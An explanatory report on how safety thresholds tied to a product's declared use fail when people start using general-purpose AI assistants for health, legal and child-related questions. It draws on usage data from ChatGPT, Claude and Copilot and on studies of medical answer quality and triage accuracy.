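# Safety thresholds for general-purpose AI models whose use shifts to higher-stakes settings after assessment

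## What is a use-based safety threshold, and how does a general-purpose model outgrow it?

A use-based safety threshold is a safety requirement whose strictness depends on what a product is for. Software that tidies up emails has to meet a lower standard than software that helps a doctor read an X-ray, because a clumsy email does less harm than a missed tumour. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have long set requirements this way, and newer rules for artificial intelligence follow the same pattern. The requirements start from the declared use, which is the use a developer states at assessment. The term for this is "intended purpose" in European law and "intended use" in US device law.

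This arrangement works less well for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into many products. The same model can draft a meeting agenda and, minutes later, answer a question about a child's fever, with no change to its software. If assessors only checked how it drafts agendas, their verdict has little bearing on whether it can answer the medical question safely.

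### Why the bar moves with the use

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so the worse a failure is, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, allows a failure that causes passengers some physical discomfort up to about once in 1,000 flight hours, and one that would normally destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion. Seat-back entertainment has no probability limit, and its maker only has to show that it won't start a fire, shock a passenger or interfere with important equipment. A screen failure that inconveniences a passenger could be much more serious if the same screen were used in the cockpit.

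Medical device law sorts products in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device into one of three classes based on its intended use and its risk to the patient or user, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. Manufacturers can sell about three-quarters of the devices in the lowest class without notifying the agency first, but they generally need its approval to sell devices in the highest class. The label's wording matters because a scalpel offered for cutting tissue has a broader intended use than one offered "for making incisions in the cornea".

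Even within medicine, how accurate a tool must be depends on how it is used. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, lists the factors to consider: how serious the condition is, whether a later check would catch an error, and whether the output triggers treatment before a clinician has seen it. A tool that misses one case in fifty might be acceptable as one check among several but not as the final check.

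The arrangement saves effort because low-risk software, such as a spell-checker, doesn't need a clinical trial. But it relies heavily on the manufacturer's declaration. UK government guidance, *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, requires manufacturers of medical software to state what the product does, whom it benefits, who should use it and where. A reader should be able to use that statement to work out the level of risk and the evidence needed. The safety threshold therefore depends on a few sentences that the manufacturer writes before most customers have started using the product.

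### Models, systems and the parties responsible

Suppose a company sells employers an office assistant whose declared use is drafting emails, summarising meetings and fixing spreadsheets. This example and its numbers are invented, but the product is ordinary.

The office assistant is a system that contains a model. People often use "model" and "system" interchangeably, including in regulation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between the two ambiguous. It proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The office assistant's chat window is one such interface. The distinction matters because one model can be part of hundreds of systems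 with different declared uses.

The European Union's AI Act places most of the responsibility on two parties, the provider and the deployer, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or, in this case, an employer, that uses the system under its own authority.

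The Act also has a term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable departures from the declared use. It covers use that doesn't match the intended purpose but may result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. "Misuse" is a harsh word for much of this, such as when an employee asks the office assistant about a rash because she already has it open.

### The assumption that the use stays fixed

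A safety threshold tied to a declared use works as planned only while the model is used as declared. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) criticise European medical device law on this ground in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. Under that law, the provider first fixes the intended use, then estimates and reduces its risks, and finally monitors the product. They argue that a user's prompt can give a language model a purpose that nobody assessed at the start. They propose that providers start from the tasks a model could foreseeably end up doing and work backward.

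In *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, Smith and Price (2025) reply that the problem is not new. Doctors already use medicines and devices "off-label", outside the purposes that regulators approved, and the existing system accepts some gap between what a product can do and what its maker intends. They also doubt that a provider could anticipate so many possible uses without making the process unworkable. They concede, however, that language models have a wider range of capabilities than earlier devices, and that open-ended dialogue makes it harder to separate what a product can do from what it is for.

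Both papers concern models adapted for medicine. The difficulty is probably greater for a product whose provider never had medicine in mind. Off-label prescribing at least involves a doctor, whereas an office assistant may answer a medical question without any professional reviewing it.

Rules about modified products compare the changed product with an assessed baseline, but general-purpose systems often have none, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The paper, from a European research centre on regulation, describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. The human resources department still ranks job candidates by hand, but some of its staff start summarising CVs with the assistant, and some go on to produce systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody has installed anything or changed a setting. The company may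 not notice the new use either. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot, in breach of the terms of use and without management's knowledge.

### Use drift and model drift

Use drift is a change in what people use a system for after its assessment, whether or not the system itself changes. Model drift is a change in the model's behaviour, for example after an update. One way to tell them apart is to rerun the original safety test a year later. The score may well change if the model has drifted. If only the use has drifted, the score stays the same, apart from some noise, even though the test no longer resembles the conversations people are having.

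Model drift, in which the model itself changes, is a separate problem. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had commercial models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Providers retired two of the four models from the first round within a year and withdrew a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) points to fine-tuning as another cause of drift. Businesses fine-tune models by training them further for a specialised task, and earlier research found that this can erode safety training even when the new data is harmless.

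A provider could deal with all of this by freezing the model, but use drift would continue. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) calls the result "use-case bias", meaning that a technically accurate model can become unsafe when people use it outside the context its evaluators had in mind. IMDRF's draft likewise lists a changed context of use, such as different patients, and changes to a third-party general-purpose model as separate hazards. Both can occur together, as when a business fine-tunes an office model for a clinic.

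### Three forms of use drift

Sometimes the people who use a system, or are assessed by it, change. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then applies it to every vacancy it advertises. The software and data stay the same, but the assessment did not cover the new applicants. The office assistant's use would drift in this way if an employer opened it to a night-shift workforce with no on-site nurse, or to employees' teenage children. A deployer can usually anticipate this change because it decides who gets an account.

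In other cases a business builds the model into a new product. CERRE describes a firm that, without changing the underlying model, connects a general assistant to a recruiting tool, which feeds in a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. Individuals can do much the same with a few lines of instructions. For *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAI's store of customised chatbots in September 2024 and found 1,055 with a health-related purpose, which people had used in more than 360,000 conversations. Of these, 624 had a professional title such as "doctor" or "therapist" in their name or description. None appeared on the US, European or Australian lists of approved medical devices that the researchers checked.

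Chu and colleagues stress that purely informational tools may not need approval, and they classified the chatbots by name and description without testing the quality of the advice. One chatbot, "Therapist • Psychologist", accounted for roughly 55% of use. Still, the survey shows that developers can easily turn a general model into a product that presents itself as a clinician.

The smallest shift happens inside a single conversation. An employee asks the office assistant how ibuprofen works. A few messages later she mentions that she takes a blood thinner and asks whether she can have two tablets tonight. She is still asking about ibuprofen, but she now needs the answer for a personal decision rather than general information. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the same shift across the field, from models used as something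 like a health textbook towards tools that may influence clinical decisions, even though general-purpose models state that people should not use them that way. A shift within a conversation is the hardest kind to govern, because no organisation decides on it and the only trace is in the text of the conversation. CERRE notes that an assistant that can plan and use other software might also take on high-risk work as one step in a larger task, even if no operator deployed it for that purpose.

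### The office assistant in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how use drift can push an unchanged model over a safety limit. The office assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a day. When the provider assesses it, 0.5% of them concern health, and 1% of its health answers are seriously wrong. For simplicity, each health conversation contains one health answer, every seriously wrong answer counts as harmful, and no other conversation can do serious harm. The safety limit is one harmful answer in 10,000 conversations.

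The harmful rate across all conversations is the health share multiplied by the error rate in health answers. At the time of assessment that is 0.5% × 1% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, and the assistant passes easily. The health share is an example of prevalence, the true proportion of conversations that belong to a category. As it rises, the harmful rate rises too, even with the same model.

| Health share | Health conversations a day | Harmful answers a day | Rate across all conversations | Result |
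|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | Passes |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the limit |
| 5% | 50,000 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | Fails |

The crossing point is the limit divided by the error rate: 0.01% ÷ 1% = 1%. Growth in traffic alone would not push the model past the limit. If traffic doubled and the health share stayed at 0.5%, there would be 100 harmful answers a day, but the rate would still be 1 in 20,000.

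The error rate can also change. Personal decisions, like the one in the ibuprofen conversation, are often harder to get right than textbook questions. If employees asked about such decisions more often and the share of seriously wrong health answers rose from 1% to 2%, the crossing point would fall to a health share of 0.5%, and the assistant would be at its limit without any more health conversations than before.

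The limit is also flawed because it applies to the average across all conversations. An employee who asks a health question faces a 1 in 100 chance of a seriously wrong answer in every row of the table. The average met the limit at first only because 99.5% of conversations were about something else. If the same limit applied to health answers alone, as it might for a medical product, the assistant would have exceeded it by a factor of 100 at the initial assessment.

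### Two ways to respond

One response is to re-assess the model's safety when its use, the system or the evidence changes. For the office assistant, that would mean estimating the health share regularly and testing its health answers properly before the share reaches 1%. This approach keeps the logic of use-based thresholds and updates the declaration to match actual use. It also requires somebody to notice the shift, and somebody with the duty and the access to run the tests. Smith and Price expect monitoring of actual use to be unavoidable, and think that much of the work will fall to health systems because providers often can't see how their product is used.

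The other response is to make the system react to the stakes of each conversation, meaning how much harm a wrong, missing or misleading answer could do. A model shows stakes-conditioned behaviour when it acts differently, for example more cautiously, because it infers that the stakes are high. This could work within a single conversation, where re-assessment is far too slow. At a health share of 5%, this behaviour would have to prevent at least 400 of the office assistant's 500 harmful answers a day to get back to the limit. Refusing every health question would prevent all 500, but it would also withhold the other 49,500 answers, and some people would come to harm without them.

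## How much medical, legal and child-facing use do general assistants now get?

Health use in real products falls in much the same range as the invented shares in the office assistant example, which were 0.5% at assessment and 5% after the drift. In one workplace assistant, health advice rounds to 0% of activity. On ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer assistant, more than 5% of messages are about healthcare. Legal use appears to be smaller, though few published figures separate it out. Child-facing use is the hardest to measure because the largest dataset excludes users under 18.

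### Health questions on ChatGPT

The 5% figure comes from *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, which OpenAI published in January 2026. It also reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare in a given week, and that more than 40 million people do so every day.

OpenAI's report gives the 40 million figure as global, although most of its other figures and stories are about the United States. Some news coverage described those people as Americans. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*, the first article on the report, now carries a correction stating that the figure is global. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* also describes them as Americans.

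Health accounts for 5% of ChatGPT messages, but one in four users send messages about it. A safety limit like the office assistant's applies to conversations, so neither figure can be compared with it directly. If health conversations contain more messages than others, they would make up less than 5% of conversations.

OpenAI also found that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. Conversations spread evenly around the clock would give a similar share, 63% if clinics opened every day and 73% if they closed at weekends. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from Microsoft's assistant. It found that personal questions about symptoms and emotional health make up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night. People are then less likely to have a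 doctor or pharmacist who could catch a wrong answer.

### Has the share risen, or only the volume?

The office assistant exceeded its limit because health made up a larger share of its use, not because traffic grew. It therefore matters whether health's share of ChatGPT use is rising or health use is just growing at the same rate as total use.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. By August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than 1 billion.

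OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a public dataset that tracks what people used ChatGPT for between July 2024 and September 2026, doesn't settle whether the share has changed. According to the data dictionary published with the first release, software sorts messages into detailed topics, which OpenAI then merges into seven broad ones. "Health, fitness, beauty or self-care" goes into "Practical Guidance", together with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. If homework questions fell while health questions rose, the published figure for "Practical Guidance" could stay flat. Some health questions probably also end up under "Seeking Information".

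OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages a month, which looks like a large enough sample for a monthly health series. A 5% health share would have a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, not counting the small amount of noise the company adds for privacy. The series would be one of the most useful statistics a provider could publish about use drift.

Other figures allow only a rough check on volume. eDiscovery Today's *Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) puts total traffic in mid-2025 at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If 5% of those were about health, that would be roughly 900 million health messages a week. In January 2026 OpenAI spoke of "billions" of health messages a week. If that means at least two billion, either total traffic had more than doubled in about six months or the health share was well above 5%.

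The best-documented trend is the move from work to personal use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers use of the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, all from consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Non-work use includes many harmless requests, such as recipes, but also people's questions about their own bodies. The instructions for OpenAI's classifier give "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message.

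Six months after signing up, individual users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That count is cumulative, so it could not fall, but it does suggest that people's first uses of an assistant are a poor guide to their later ones. On consumer plans, health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), which gives no figure for it. The fastest-growing use overall, however, was making and analysing images and other media, which made up 7.8% of messages.

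The volume of health use has certainly risen. Its share may well have risen too, given the shift towards personal use, but OpenAI's public data isn't enough to confirm it.

### Health use in other datasets

Researchers outside the company have found health shares somewhat above 5%. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health accounted for 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. In each country, roughly half or more of the health conversations were about the user's own health. The participants were paid crowd workers, two-thirds of them men and many students, so these figures are not national averages.

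The result also depends on how researchers define "health". A companion paper by the same pair, *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026), analysed the same conversations. It reports that 9.2% of Brazilian conversations fell in the health and wellness cluster and 17.3% in a broader health theme, compared with the 11.6% above. If an office assistant's safety limit were a health share of 1%, the definition of "health" would need to be settled before that share was measured.

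The companion paper also cites Karnam and colleagues' separate study of donated histories as evidence of substantial growth in health and mental-health use. This is the most direct sign of a trend, although "growth" could refer to volume as well as share.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts only conversations in which users asked its assistant, Claude, what to do in their own lives. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Around 6% of these were requests for such guidance, and 27% of those requests concerned health and wellness, so health guidance made up about 1.6% of the 639,000. The true health share must be higher, because Anthropic excluded questions that only sought information, such as how a drug works.

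Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and medical questions are among those that increase, according to usage data that Anthropic (2026) published in June. A provider that measured the medical share of its use only on weekdays would probably underestimate it.

Published data on Copilot describe health conversations in detail but don't give their share of all use. Costa-Gomes and colleagues started with more than 500,000 consumer conversations from January 2026 that Microsoft's software had already labelled as health and fitness. About 40% asked for general information, though the researchers suspect that some of these questions had a personal worry behind them. Nearly one in five conversations concerned the user's own symptoms, test results or conditions. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that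 Microsoft handles more than 50 million health questions a day, but that total combines Copilot with Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which is sold to employers, is the closest real counterpart to the office assistant. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) sorts Copilot Chat use by type of work activity. Advising people on healthcare or wellness rounds to 0% of use, and preparing medical documents rounds to 1% of users' goals. Because these categories describe job tasks, an employee's question about her own rash may be counted in another category.

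| Product | Period | What the figure counts | Health share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, worldwide | Published January 2026 | Messages | Over 5% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, worldwide | Published January 2026 | Weekly users who ask at least once | About 25% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, four countries | December 2022 to February 2026 | Donated conversations | 5.4% to 11.6% | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella |
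| Claude | March to April 2026 | Conversations seeking personal guidance on health | About 1.6% | Anthropic |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Published 2026 | Activity classed as health advice | Rounds to 0% | *AI in the Enterprise* |

For a provider, the gap between the workplace and consumer figures is the most important practical finding. If employees began using the office assistant the way people use ChatGPT at home, its share of health use would move from roughly the first row of the earlier table to the last, and the assistant would fail the safety threshold.

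### Legal questions

Legal use is harder to estimate because the large datasets rarely give it its own category. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the "Seeking Information" category for ChatGPT use covers anything from symptoms to celebrity trivia to legal clarifications.

The Claude data give an upper bound for legal guidance. Law is one of nine areas of personal guidance in Anthropic's analysis but is not among the four largest. The smallest of those four, personal finance, accounts for 11% of guidance conversations, so legal guidance accounts for less than that, or less than about 0.7% of all conversations sampled. This excludes requests to draft a contract or explain a statute. In Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, advising on legal or regulatory matters rounds to 0% of users' goals and 1% of what the assistant does.

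A small share of use can still carry a lot of risk. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations. One group, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, sampled about 250,000 conversations from April and May. It rated 12% of those containing a practical task as high-stakes, meaning that they could have substantial professional, legal, financial or personal consequences. The figure was nearly a quarter for legal and financial guidance, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic's own study found that some people asking about immigration routes had turned to Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional.

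Some of this demand is seasonal. Tax questions on Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An assessor who sampled conversations only in May would have seen very little of this seasonal demand.

### Children as users and as subjects

An assistant can affect children when they use it themselves or when an adult asks on their behalf. Usage data provide little information about children's direct use. The first release of OpenAI's Signals sample covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so a twelve-year-old who gives a false birth date or borrows a parent's account counts as an adult. Surveys of families can estimate how many children use assistants, but not what share of an assistant's conversations comes from them, and a per-conversation safety limit depends on that share.

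The second kind of use appears in the data. One in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. Infant and child health made up 6.8% of symptom conversations, and symptom questions were 10.9% of health questions, so this comes to about 0.7% of health use. If the office assistant had the same mix and health made up 5% of its use, it would get around 370 conversations a day about a child's symptoms or development, even if no child had an account.

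Some people ask health questions on behalf of a dependant, and how often they do so varies by country and gender. In donated ChatGPT histories from Nigeria, 11% of health conversations by women were about a dependant, compared with 1% of those by men, while in India the figure was 3% for both. Anthropic also found questions about infant care among the high-stakes conversations on Claude. A minimum age for users does not address this kind of use, and the person typing may leave out important details because they are describing someone else's symptoms.

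### When a provider declares the use itself

Sacra's *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats* cites OpenAI's figure that 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health before it launched a separate health product. A provider that has counted this many people asking about health can hardly treat such use as a surprise. OpenAI responded with ChatGPT Health, which keeps medical data apart from everyday chats. According to Sacra, users can connect medical records and wellness apps, then ask for help with a test result or a doctor's appointment.

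A dedicated product gives assessors something specific to test, but it covers only the people who switch to it. Anyone can still ask about chest pain in an ordinary chat, where the declared use hasn't changed.

In its January report, OpenAI also urged the FDA to clarify how a consumer AI medical device could gain approval. It objects that the agency evaluates devices disease by disease and could therefore ask for data on every condition an assistant might discuss, which OpenAI calls neither feasible nor necessary. The feasibility concern is reasonable, since a general assistant may get questions about thousands of conditions, but developers would still have to show in some other way that the answers are safe.

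Microsoft and Anthropic are also adapting to medical use, though both still place it outside their products' intended purpose. Microsoft set up a consumer health team in November 2024, connected Copilot to directories of US doctors and added answer cards written with Harvard Health. In the same article, Tolmachev and colleagues state that Copilot is not intended to diagnose or treat disease and doesn't replace professional advice. Anthropic says that it did not design Claude for medical guidance, but it plans to build evaluations for high-stakes areas, including health and law.

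### Use outside the published counts

Nearly all these figures describe people using a company's own consumer app. OpenAI's Signals data exclude enterprise accounts, and the Copilot health study excluded business and educational accounts. The outside researchers who studied Claude got no data from business customers. Donated chat histories cover only ChatGPT, so they miss people who use an assistant inside WhatsApp or a search engine.

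The largest gap in the data is probably use through an application programming interface (API), which lets a business build a model into its own product. Anthropic's June data include some API traffic, and personal use is lower there than in the chat app. But a clinic's symptom checker could count as work rather than personal use, and the data cover only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly. Averages are also misleading, because a health chatbot built on a general model might have a health share close to 100% yet barely change the model's overall share.

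Use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is even harder to track. A hospital, law firm or toy maker can run one on its own computers, which leaves the developer with no record of the conversations.

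## Does a general safety assessment predict performance in these uses?

A general safety assessment predicts performance in these uses only weakly, judging by health, the area with the most evidence. Recent models answer written medical questions well, and in some comparisons better than doctors. Results are often worse when ordinary people use the models, when questions come in another language, or when the person asking has a medical history that changes the right answer. Part of the gap comes from the tests, though, and one widely reported failure rate changes greatly with the answer format. There is much less direct evidence on legal and child-facing use.

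### Risky answers in real conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected donated ChatGPT histories that include 15,555 health conversations. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and they scored each conversation by its worst answer. The median score was 6, but 21% to 26% of conversations, depending on the country, scored 3 or lower, which the researchers count as high-risk.

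About 8% to 12% of conversations seeking general health information were high-risk, compared with 33% to 40% of those about symptoms and 40% to 48% of those about managing a condition. If the employee asks the office assistant how ibuprofen works, and then whether she can take it tonight with her blood thinner, she moves from the safer group to a riskier one. An assessment built on textbook questions would mostly test the health uses where ChatGPT already does best.

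Some advice is safe for most people but not for the person who asked. In 5,657 conversations, the users had revealed something relevant to their health in earlier chats. When the judge model was given that information, the share it rated high-risk rose from 29% to 45%. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for muscle tone to someone who had undergone surgery on the small intestine. The judge model identified only a minor risk of injury without the earlier information, but a risk of severe hernia with it.

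Upgrades didn't reduce the risk over most of the period. In India the high-risk share rose from 10.9% with GPT-3.5 to 28.9% with GPT-5.1, and it also rose in the other three countries. The same pattern appeared among 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, had much lower rates in India and Nigeria, but those rates come from at most 282 conversations per country. Some of the rise may reflect longer chats, because each conversation is scored by its worst answer and longer ones have more chances to score badly. OpenAI has since replaced all these models.

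These ratings measure risk, and nobody knows how many users came to harm. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in each, but did not check those the judge had passed. The figure of 21% to 26% therefore can't replace the 1% of seriously wrong answers assumed for the office assistant. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers in a test of five chatbots were "highly problematic", which is a similar proportion but a different measure again.

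### Better scores from newer models

OpenAI's models appear to have improved markedly since the donated conversations end in February 2026, according to the company's own figures. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a comparison in which physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these with answers from several models, 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, above both the physicians and the older models. It also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for missing information.

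OpenAI adds that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting level, which matters for a safety limit because a 71% fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The measure also covers only factual errors, so it could miss advice like the exercise advice above, which was reasonable in general but dangerous for one user.

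Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports results from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of harder clinical conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses, so the test is deliberately hard. But OpenAI both built it and ran its own models on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises the question of how much of the 11-point advantage comes from the clinical setup and how much from the benchmark's design. Either way, the same model scored quite differently depending on the product around it, and an assessment of the model alone would miss that difference.

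Current models rank differently in health than elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics test and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a general reasoning benchmark. But the same model scores 52 on the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 61 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 58. These benchmarks measure ability more than safety, and an index score of 52 doesn't mean 48% of answers are wrong. Still, a buyer who chose a model for health questions by its general scores could pick a weaker one.

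Two smaller tests looked at triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of the UK's NHS 111 service. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS tool referred a patient with acute glaucoma for a phone call from a nurse. The result is encouraging, but five cases are too few to establish a low error rate. A chatbot that missed one emergency in three would still recognise all five about 13% of the time.

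The other, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, scored 150 responses from each of three recent models to respiratory questions. Under-triage occurred in 4.7% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. In high-risk cases the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. Severe under-triage was rarer, at 1.3%, 3.3% and 5.3%, and those differences between models could be due to chance.

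If the office assistant's health answers went wrong at ChatGPT-5.5's rate of severe under-triage, the assistant would reach its safety limit at a health share of 0.75% instead of 1%. At Grok 4.1's rate, it would reach the limit at about 0.19%, so it would already have failed its first assessment, when the health share was 0.5%. Respiratory symptoms are probably riskier than the average health question, so neither figure is a forecast. But the provider could not learn from a test of email drafting which of the two cases applied.

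### Good answers that don't reach the user

Most medical benchmarks give the model a complete, well-organised case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when a person has to describe the case. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

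When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. Alone, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases, but in conversations with participants it did so in only 65.7%. Many participants had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information. Information was also lost when participants decided what to take from the conversation. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them correct, and participants were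 not much better at picking out the correct ones.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on medical licensing exam questions that matched the scenarios, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results for identifying conditions showed no relationship to the real participants' results.

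The study dates from autumn 2024, and newer models have superseded all three models it used. Participants were also imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful or less frightened than real patients. Newer models may ask better questions, as OpenAI's physicians found, but those physicians were rating written responses. Their ratings don't show whether a worried person would understand the advice and act on it.

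*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first description and a usable medical case the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the eventually accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A benchmark that starts with a finished history therefore leaves much of the doctor's work untested.

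Medical training appears to help people use a model well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 medical students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Students know which details matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, while an employee asking the office assistant about her rash may not be able to do either.

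However, training doesn't remove the risk of trusting a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians' accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

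Supervision offers another safeguard. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study also tested a supervised chatbot with one defined job, which is very different from an office assistant that someone happens to ask about chest pain.

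### How much of the triage failure comes from the test?

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report an early independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short patient cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which produced 960 responses. The product was asked to assign each case one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

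ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). All 64 came from four cases of either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a routine appointment.

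*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 52% depends heavily on the test's design. The original instructions required the model to answer with a letter from A to D and didn't allow it to ask questions. The researchers ran the same 60 cases on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format but not the medical facts. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and newer versions have since superseded the models they used.

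| Format, for the four emergency cases | Under-triage across six models |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter with an explanation | 17% |
| Patient-style wording, answer as a single letter | 21% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Patient-style wording, answer in free text | 50% |

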